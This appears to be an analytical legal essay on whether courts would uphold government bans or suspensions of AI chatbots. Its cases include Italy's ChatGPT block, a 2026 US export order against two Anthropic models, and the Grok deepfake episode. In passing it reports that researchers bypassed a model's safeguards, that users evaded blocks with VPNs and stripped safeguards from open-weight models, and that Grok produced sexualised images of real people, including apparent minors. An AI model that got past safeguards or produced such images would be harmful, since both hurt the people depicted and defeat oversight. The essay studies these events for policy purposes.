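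Whether a court would uphold an AI ban depends on who challenges it. For a law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise files, the ban regulates how lawyers work, so the state needs only a reasonable ground. For a start-up whose only business is running the chatbot, the ban looks more like the cap on pharmacies, because no qualification or safety measure would allow the start-up to resume its business. But a German court might respond that the start-up's occupation is developing software, and that the ban rules out only one possible product. A suspension is easier to defend, since the provider can end it by meeting the conditions.

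### India's judgment on cryptocurrency

The closest precedent for a ban on a new and lawful technology comes from India. In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered all the banks it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies such as Bitcoin, and to close existing customers' accounts within three months. Owning and trading the currencies remained legal, but exchanges, the online platforms where people buy and sell them, could hardly operate without bank accounts.

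The Supreme Court struck down the order on 4 March 2020. Justice Ramasubramanian (2020), writing for three judges in *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India*, applied Article 19(1)(g) of the Indian constitution, which guarantees citizens the right to carry on any occupation, trade or business. He reasoned that a bank account is the "lifeline" of a business, so the central bank had a heavy burden to justify a restriction that came close to a prohibition.

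The central bank could not meet this standard. The judges accepted that it could act before harm occurred, and that its views on the financial system deserved respect. But they wanted evidence of "at least some semblance of any damage" to the banks it was protecting, and the central bank had shown none after five years of warnings about virtual currencies. The government was also undecided. A committee of officials had at first thought a ban might be an extreme tool that would make illegal dealing harder to trace, and had proposed regulated exchanges instead. Within a year it recommended a total ban, which parliament had not passed.

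The central bank had also issued its order without considering milder measures. It considered them only in September 2019, after the court told it to respond to the exchanges' proposals, which included identity checks and minimum capital. It rejected them all, and the judges declined to examine its reasons closely. IndiaCorpLaw's *Towards a Proportionate Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currencies* criticises the judges for this, arguing that such a light burden of proof makes the search for alternatives meaningless. The criticism seems fair. The exchanges won mainly because there was no evidence of damage, and a regulator with some evidence might have won despite considering the alternatives so late.

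The case resembles an AI ban. The technology was lawful and popular, and three of the exchanges alone had about 1.7 million verified users. The regulator acted more on the fear of future harm than on evidence of past harm. It also acted against the exchanges through services they depended on, much as a government might order app stores, payment firms or hosting companies to drop a chatbot.

The precedent is more useful against bans based on possible harm than against bans based on harm that has already happened. A government that blocked a chatbot because it might leak data would lack evidence of actual harm, as the Indian central bank did, but one that blocked Grok in January 2026 could point to sexual images of real people that the tool had already produced.

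A later judgment also limits the protection businesses can expect. The Supreme Court of India (2021) upheld a pandemic rule that stopped Indian middlemen from buying protective equipment in one foreign country and selling it in another. The goods never entered India, but the court accepted that the trade reduced the world supply from which India might need to buy. It refused to apply a stricter test merely because the rule was a complete prohibition, and warned that constitutional rights must not become "a weapon in the arsenal of private businesses" against regulation in the public interest.

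The two results are compatible because the second rule covered one class of goods during an emergency, and the state could explain how each sale might harm the public. An AI regulator that can give a similar explanation has a good chance of winning in an Indian court.

### Providers, dependent firms and workers

Ramasubramanian also separated the people affected by the order into three groups, which is useful in any case about a banned tool. Hobbyists who traded virtual currencies for fun had no claim, because the right covers only occupations and businesses. Professional traders had a claim but could still swap one currency for another or use foreign services. Only the exchanges had suffered a "deadly blow", because they had found no other way to survive.

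People who use a chatbot for pleasure or private errands are in the hobbyists' position, and their claim rests on freedom of expression. People who use one at work are like the traders, because they can usually switch to another tool or return to older methods.

The provider resembles the exchanges, but a large company may be less vulnerable than they were. A ban on one AI product in one country would be a setback for Google, but it could close a small national company that has no other product. A court that looked only at total sales would miss this difference.

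Firms that build on the tool are the easiest to overlook. They can lose their product overnight because of another company's failings. Their survival depends on how quickly they can switch to a different model, so a notice period would help them more than it would help the provider. An employee who loses her job at such a firm also suffers a serious loss, but she may struggle to show that the ban affected her own rights directly enough.

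Nationality can also matter. The Indian central bank argued that the exchanges could not invoke Article 19(1)(g) because companies are not citizens. This objection failed only because the exchanges' founders and shareholders had joined the case. An American AI company facing a ban in India might need Indian shareholders or business customers to bring this claim.

### American law and the "right to compute"

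American courts protect businesses' economic freedom far less than German courts do, although *Lochner Abroad*, a comparison of German and American constitutional law, describes the two constitutions as similar in many fundamental respects. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it restricted their freedom of contract. The court abandoned that approach in the 1930s, and an ordinary economic regulation now needs only a conceivable link to a legitimate purpose, a test known as rational basis.

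The test is very easy to pass. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The US Supreme Court thought the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases but upheld it, because legislators could have had a reason for it. A state that banned a chatbot would not need the evidence that the Indian court demanded. An American AI company therefore has a strong reason to argue that the ban restricts speech.

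Some state legislators want to give computing stronger protection by statute. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). If a government restriction on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes infringes citizens' rights to property and free expression, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that courts apply to censorship. The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it includes chatbots.

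The compelling interests listed in the act include protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes. If a Montana agency tried to block Grok over sexual images, it could rely on that interest, but it would still have to explain why it was also blocking translations and homework help. A rule against making or sharing the images would be much easier to defend.

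In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, the law's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, compared the right to compute to freedom of the press. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that states should punish harmful conduct without restricting computing power, and that researchers and start-ups may need permission to use ordinary tools if states don't pass right-to-compute laws. Barkley and Chinault both work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws.

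The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state legislators to adopt, offers a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. Barkley and Chinault list bills in Ohio and South Carolina during 2026, but only Montana's had become law. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, and a later bill there ended in "interim study" without becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

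Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* is more critical of right-to-compute laws. It points out that they would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI, and that they are "conveniently" appearing just as some of the world's biggest corporations race to build data centres. Montana's act does include infrastructure in its broad definition of computational resources, but it also lets governments deal with nuisances that data centres cause.

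The protection is also limited, because Montana's act is an ordinary statute. It binds state agencies, counties and cities, but it cannot override federal law, and a later legislature could repeal it or pass a ban that departs from it. The act protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful. It declares that the right is already part of Montana's constitution, but the state's courts would have to agree before the right could bind the legislature. For now, a Montana company has a strong argument against a city council's ban on its chatbot, but a much weaker one against a ban passed by the legislature.

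## Does the ban have a legal basis and a fair procedure?

Once a court finds that a ban interferes with a right, it asks whether the authorities had the legal power to impose it and used that power fairly. Turkey lost the YouTube case on this question, and even a government with strong evidence of harm can lose on it.

The details vary from country to country, but an order against an AI tool generally needs:

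- a law that allows this kind of order, since a power to fine a company does not include a power to shut down its service
- an authority with the competence, meaning the legal responsibility, to issue it
- wording clear enough for people to foresee when the authority may use the power
- notice to the company and a chance to reply, before the order if time allows and soon afterwards if not
- stated reasons that the company can answer
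- a time limit, or a date by which the authority must review the order
- access to a court that can suspend or annul the order

In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a rule counts as law only if people can find it and it is precise enough to guide their conduct. Under the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulators should also hear a company before taking a measure against it, give written reasons and mention the right to go to court.

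Urgency can change the order of these steps. If a chatbot is producing sexual images of children, a regulator cannot be expected to spend a month exchanging letters before it acts. It can still give reasons the day it acts, hear the company within days and set a date for review. A hearing also helps the regulator, because the company usually knows best whether it can carry out an order as written.

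### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its decision fining OpenAI, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

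The Garante's order of 30 March led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy. The order relied on Article 58 of the GDPR, which explicitly lets a data protection authority ban data processing temporarily or permanently. Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check whether users were children.

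The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, without hearing OpenAI first. The company had 20 days to report what it was doing about the problems. Within a week, the Garante discussed them with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video call.

On 11 April the Garante set its conditions for suspending the ban. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to the use of their data for training, add an age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with obtaining a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks, long before it imposed any fine.

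Most of this procedure was sound. The Garante had an express power to ban processing, OpenAI had no recognised base elsewhere in the EU, and the company received reasons it could answer. The weakest point was that the ban had no fixed end date. For twelve days OpenAI did not know exactly what it had to do to get ChatGPT back online.

### The fine and the one-stop-shop rule

The Garante took much longer to decide on the fine. It notified OpenAI of the alleged infringements on 26 January 2024, received a written defence in March and held a hearing in April. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had given people too little information and had not checked users' ages. It also found that the company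 had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach and had not run the earlier campaign as ordered.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, and her reasons became public in May. OpenAI had raised ten objections, but Colla ruled on only one, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

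The objection concerned the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under this rule, a company that handles personal data across the EU has one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. Without it, the company could face different demands from a regulator in every country. The lead authority takes the decisions and must cooperate with the other regulators concerned. The rule doesn't cover a company with no establishment in the EU, so each national regulator can act against it on its own territory.

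OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case three weeks earlier, and the fine came more than eight months later.

The Garante had sent Ireland the file on conduct that it considered ongoing, but argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before the Irish regulator took over. Colla rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under the opinion, if a company creates its main EU establishment while a case is open, the case moves to the lead authority there, and only a final decision fixes which regulator is competent. The opinion does not bind courts, but Colla treated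 it as an authoritative guide.

The Board had written in its opinion that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the Garante took this to exclude infringements that had ended. Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to decide how long an infringement had lasted before it knew whether the regulator could act. Regulators in other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

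Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this reasoning unpersuasive. They argue that a lead authority gets its competence from the company's establishment, and that OpenAI's conduct around the launch ended before the establishment existed. They doubt that Ireland can punish that conduct, and if it can't, nobody can. A company such as DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating, could then avoid every pending fine by opening an office in time. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

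Christakis and Monga go too far when they say that Colla erased the distinction without examining it, because she gave several reasons for rejecting it. But she did not explain what Ireland could do about infringements that ended before it became responsible. A rule meant to give companies a single regulator would be working badly if no regulator could act on some of their conduct.

Colla did not rule on nine objections, including those about whether OpenAI's data practices were lawful and whether the fine was proportionate. She also did not annul the suspension of March 2023, which was a separate order. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

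Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures, for up to three months, if people's rights need urgent protection. A regulator in Rome or Warsaw could suspend a chatbot whose maker is based in Dublin, provided it could show this urgency. Colla mentioned the exception but found no such urgency behind a fine that the Garante imposed a year and a half after ChatGPT's return.

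### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

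The order covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have lost access to the model she was working on. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

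Anthropic shut both models down for everyone within hours. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

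Even with a week's notice, Anthropic probably could not have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. But if officials had shown the company a draft, they would have learned that the order would cut off Americans too. They could then have either narrowed the order or openly decided to withdraw the models from everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) noted that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

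### The government's reasons and the objections

The government was worried about cyberattacks. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the order as a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If Sacks is right, Anthropic knew the government was worried, although it still had no notice of this particular order.

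There is a reasonable argument for acting first. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* similarly defends stopping access immediately and settling the technical dispute afterwards. Anthropic had also added to the alarm by describing an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that one security researcher said the company had written the government's legal case itself.

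Anthropic replied that less capable models, including a competitor's, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The government had not restricted those models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

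If other models could do the same, restricting only two would have achieved little. Hoefer sees an unresolved choice between controlling only new capabilities and controlling dangerous ones wherever they appear. Either policy can be defensible, but a company can foresee an order only if the government has said which policy it follows. The government had instead suggested that it would not restrict models in this way. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that an executive order issued earlier that month had ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models, the most advanced ones.

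### Whether export law covers a chatbot

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American firms that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says these letters usually concern specific customers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

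Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order did not fit one of the rules Lutnick cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreigner, and Lutnick did not identify a military-intelligence use. He also cited a broader power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

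Both powers require an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Those rules would fit a case in which Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. But ordinary users send a question to Anthropic's servers and receive an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

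The government could respond that a foreign company might send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

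Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they would help a foreign state attack computer networks, and the government could then restrict them. But to justify cutting off all foreign users, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. Many legislators evidently thought that existing law did not cover it.

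The order also raises a First Amendment question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that freedom of expression requires access to tools like these, and that export controls imposed without clear and fair standards are especially suspect, citing encryption cases of the 1990s such as *Bernstein*. Customers' right to receive information is probably a stronger basis for a challenge, and customers could also argue that a licence requirement resembles prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens.

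### A lawsuit without a ruling

No court answered these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court to have the order set aside. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the company's argument that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules.

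Legion would have faced an obstacle that OpenAI did not face in Rome, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of government agencies. A challenger can still argue that an order exceeds the department's powers or violates the Constitution, but will struggle to win just by showing that the department's reasons were weak. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

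The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the permission covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

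By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models for testing, to report serious weaknesses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

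These terms may well improve security, but the two sides negotiated them while Anthropic's newest products were offline. The Garante also demanded changes before it let ChatGPT return, but its demands followed from duties in the GDPR, so anyone could check them against the law. Anthropic had no published standard for judging what the government wanted, so it could not easily tell a legal requirement from a favour.

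### What an authority should have on file

Courts judge an order largely on the evidence the authority had when issuing it. In a separate dispute, the US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). WNYC reported her finding under the headline *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

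A regulator can also lose in court after proving most of its case. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that in March 2026 a Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but annulled the company's €746 million fine, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before imposing it.

The export order might have had a similar weakness. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that his department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reported that when he was pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A judge would have wanted to see what the centre had concluded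 before 12 June.

An authority that expects a challenge should have these documents ready before it acts:

| Requirement | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Legal power | The exact provision, and why it covers this service and everyone the order affects |
| Competence | A check of which authority is responsible, repeated just before any final decision |
| Foreseeability | Published criteria, or earlier decisions that show when the authority uses the power |
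| Hearing | The company's reply, or the reason there was no time to ask for one and the date of a later hearing |
| Reasons | Dated evidence of the harm, and a comparison with similar tools that remain available |
| Time limit | An end date or review date, and the conditions for lifting the order sooner |
| Court review | The court and the deadline for a challenge, and evidence that a judge can examine even if part of it is secret |

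A regulator can also go to a judge first. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission made an urgent application to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

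## Does the ban achieve its aim?

An authority with the power to impose a ban must also show that the ban is suitable, meaning that it helps achieve its aim at least in part. A ban that prevented a tenth of the harm would probably meet this low standard, although the small benefit would count against it later, at the balancing stage.

A court can't apply even this standard until the authority says exactly what the aim is. "Making AI safe" is too vague, because almost any restriction contributes to it and no evidence could show that a restriction doesn't.

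Whether the Italian order that took ChatGPT offline in 2023 achieved its aim depends on what that aim was. If it was to stop OpenAI from collecting more data from conversations with Italians, the block was clearly suitable, because people in Italy couldn't open the chatbot. If it was to keep children away from unsuitable answers, the block worked until they found another chatbot. But it did little for people whose data OpenAI had already used in training, because the models still existed and someone in France could still ask about a person in Italy. An authority that states its aim only as "privacy" can use a ban's effect on new data collection to obscure how little it does about data already used in training.

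Indonesia's block on Grok has a similar problem. It could stop people in Indonesia from making sexual images of their neighbours, but a man in another country could still make one of an Indonesian woman and post it where her colleagues would see it.

Under EU law, a state should also pursue its aim consistently. In *Hartlauer* (2009), Austria had refused to let a company open dental clinics because it saw no need for more, but it let dentists set up group practices offering the same services without assessing need. The Court of Justice held that the rule was not suitable for achieving Austria's stated aims. A government that blocks one chatbot for sending data abroad can expect the objection that others do the same. It may block the chatbot with the worst practices first, but it should be able to explain that choice.

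### The effect on programmers in Italy

Most measurements of a ban's effects come from Italy. The block there began without warning, lasted about four weeks and did not apply in neighbouring countries, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared changes in people's work in Italy with changes in similar countries over the same days, and attributed the difference to the ban. This attribution is valid only if nothing else affected Italy differently at the time.

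Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban. This figure covers only software releases (finished versions that other people can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The chance that such a user published a release on a given day fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, but soon recovered. Their total activity did not fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

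A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, except that Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed on their projects.

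Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The second result is more reliable because it stayed significant after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty answers, and cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

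Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. In Italy, productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the newest users and did not change significantly among the rest.

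Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the periods studied, arguing that a few days are too short to show how people develop software. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own results show a drop of 8.7% in the first week. The two teams also used different comparison countries, measures of work and definitions of inexperience. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as inexperienced, about half their sample, whereas Bonabi and colleagues included only the newest quarter of theirs. Nobody has settled which result is right, so a government or company that cites only one of these papers in court omits conflicting evidence.

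### Share prices and analysts

A third study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), compared the stock market performance of 228 Italian companies with that of 228 companies elsewhere in Europe, matched by industry, size and profitability. Italian firms in industries where AI could do most of the work, such as information and professional services, underperformed by around 9% during the ban. Small and young firms did worse than large and old ones.

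The 9% figure describes how the exposed firms' shares performed relative to other firms' shares. The team found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. The figure also measures investors' beliefs. If the loss of ChatGPT had lowered the exposed firms' shares, they should have recovered when it came back, but they did not do so in the following two months. The team suggests that investors still feared further regulation, but something else may have been depressing these shares.

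The evidence on financial analysts is stronger, because it compares analysts in and outside Italy who followed the same Italian company. In a sample of 177 analysts and 112 companies, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, adds that detection software found less AI-written text in the Italian analysts' reports during the ban. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

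None of these studies measured whether the ban made anyone's data safer, which was its purpose. They do provide indirect evidence that it reduced use, since a ban that everyone ignored would not have changed the analysts' reports. If the aim was to stop new conversations from reaching OpenAI, the Italian ban was probably suitable. The economic losses are more relevant to whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

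These results are hard to apply to a ban today. ChatGPT was four months old in March 2023, and most people used it by visiting a website. Far more people use such tools now, and companies have built them into their own software, so a ban would probably cause more disruption.

On the other hand, Italians had few substitutes for ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky say they could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but this seems to be wrong. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, Bard had a waiting list during the ban and reached the EU only in July 2023, and Anthropic launched Claude in Europe in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, stayed available. To test whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. The ban had similar effects on both, so few people seem to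 have switched. Today, users who lost access to one chatbot could quickly switch to another.

There seems to be no comparable study of the 2026 restrictions. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok that January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, warned that such bans could push harmful content into less regulated spaces or lead users to get around the bans, but gave no measurements of either. The evidence of disruption from the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 is also anecdotal, and comes largely from a company that was suing over the suspension.

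### Getting around a block

People usually get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their internet traffic through a server in another country. OpenAI's block in Italy relied on internet addresses, so someone in Italy using a VPN could appear to be in Switzerland.

Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on how many people used VPNs, so they looked at Google searches. On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher than they estimated it would otherwise have been, and it averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is peak interest, so the points are not percentages of all searches. They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. Ordinary use barely changed, but use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9.4%.

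Searches for VPNs fell back within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky take this as a sign that people had found a way around the ban, though some may have given up looking.

A ban can be suitable even if some people get around it, just as a customs rule can be suitable despite smuggling. But circumvention changes who the ban affects. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so an accountant at a large firm loses the tool while a teenager at home can still use it. Circumvention can also defeat the ban's purpose. If the state blocks a chatbot for privacy reasons, a person who installs a free VPN to reach it sends all their browsing through another company, which may be less careful with their data.

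Still, many people don't try to get around a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a field experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave Chinese internet users tools for getting around censorship. Access alone did not lead them to seek out uncensored news. They changed their habits only when the experimenters also encouraged them to read it.

### Moving to another tool

Users can also obey the ban and switch to another tool, which economists call displacement. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot to make ten abusive images a month, 10,000 in all. The government blocks the chatbot, and 700 of them stop making the images. Another 200 move to a similar service and still make ten each. The last 100 install an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so they can run it on their own computers. They remove its safeguards and make 30 images each a month.

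Use of the banned tool has stopped, but the number of abusive images has only halved, to 5,000. If the last group had made 80 images each, the ban would have achieved nothing. A regulator that counts visits to the blocked website would report complete success in both cases.

A block does not stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Whether this matters again depends on the ban's aim. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so users who lose its app can run the same model at home without sending their conversations to China. That is a good result for a privacy regulator but a worse one for a regulator worried about what the model can help people do, because users have the same abilities and nobody is monitoring how they use them.

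A ban's effect also depends on how the harm is spread among users. A ban that deters nine in ten users prevents most of the harm if thousands of casual users each cause a little of it, but may prevent almost none if a few skilled attackers cause nearly all of it, because they are the most likely to find another way. Security bans on tools with close substitutes are therefore often less effective than they seem. A government can answer this objection by showing that the banned model does something the substitutes can't, which is what the US government and Anthropic disagreed about in June 2026.

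### The scale of the Grok images

The best evidence that blocking one tool can matter comes from Grok. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

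CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It counted 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, and applied that share to the total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The figure for children rests on only 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes in judging who was a child.

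The definition matters more than the sampling. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This includes images of a woman who asked to see herself in a bikini and images of people who don't exist. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images. It also excludes everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, so it could understate what the tool produced.

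Two other counts help to check it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using two AI models and checking a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026) collected a separate set of images, mostly from before the peak, for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

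| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 (from 1 to 7 January) | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

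The three counts measure different things, but all indicate abuse on a very large scale. Their figures for children differ more. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share. But that 2% includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and an AI model estimated the ages.

### Why a mass-market source matters

Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, and Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Someone determined to make such an image in January 2026 could have done so without Grok, but few people had been determined enough. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of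 the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" of Grok.

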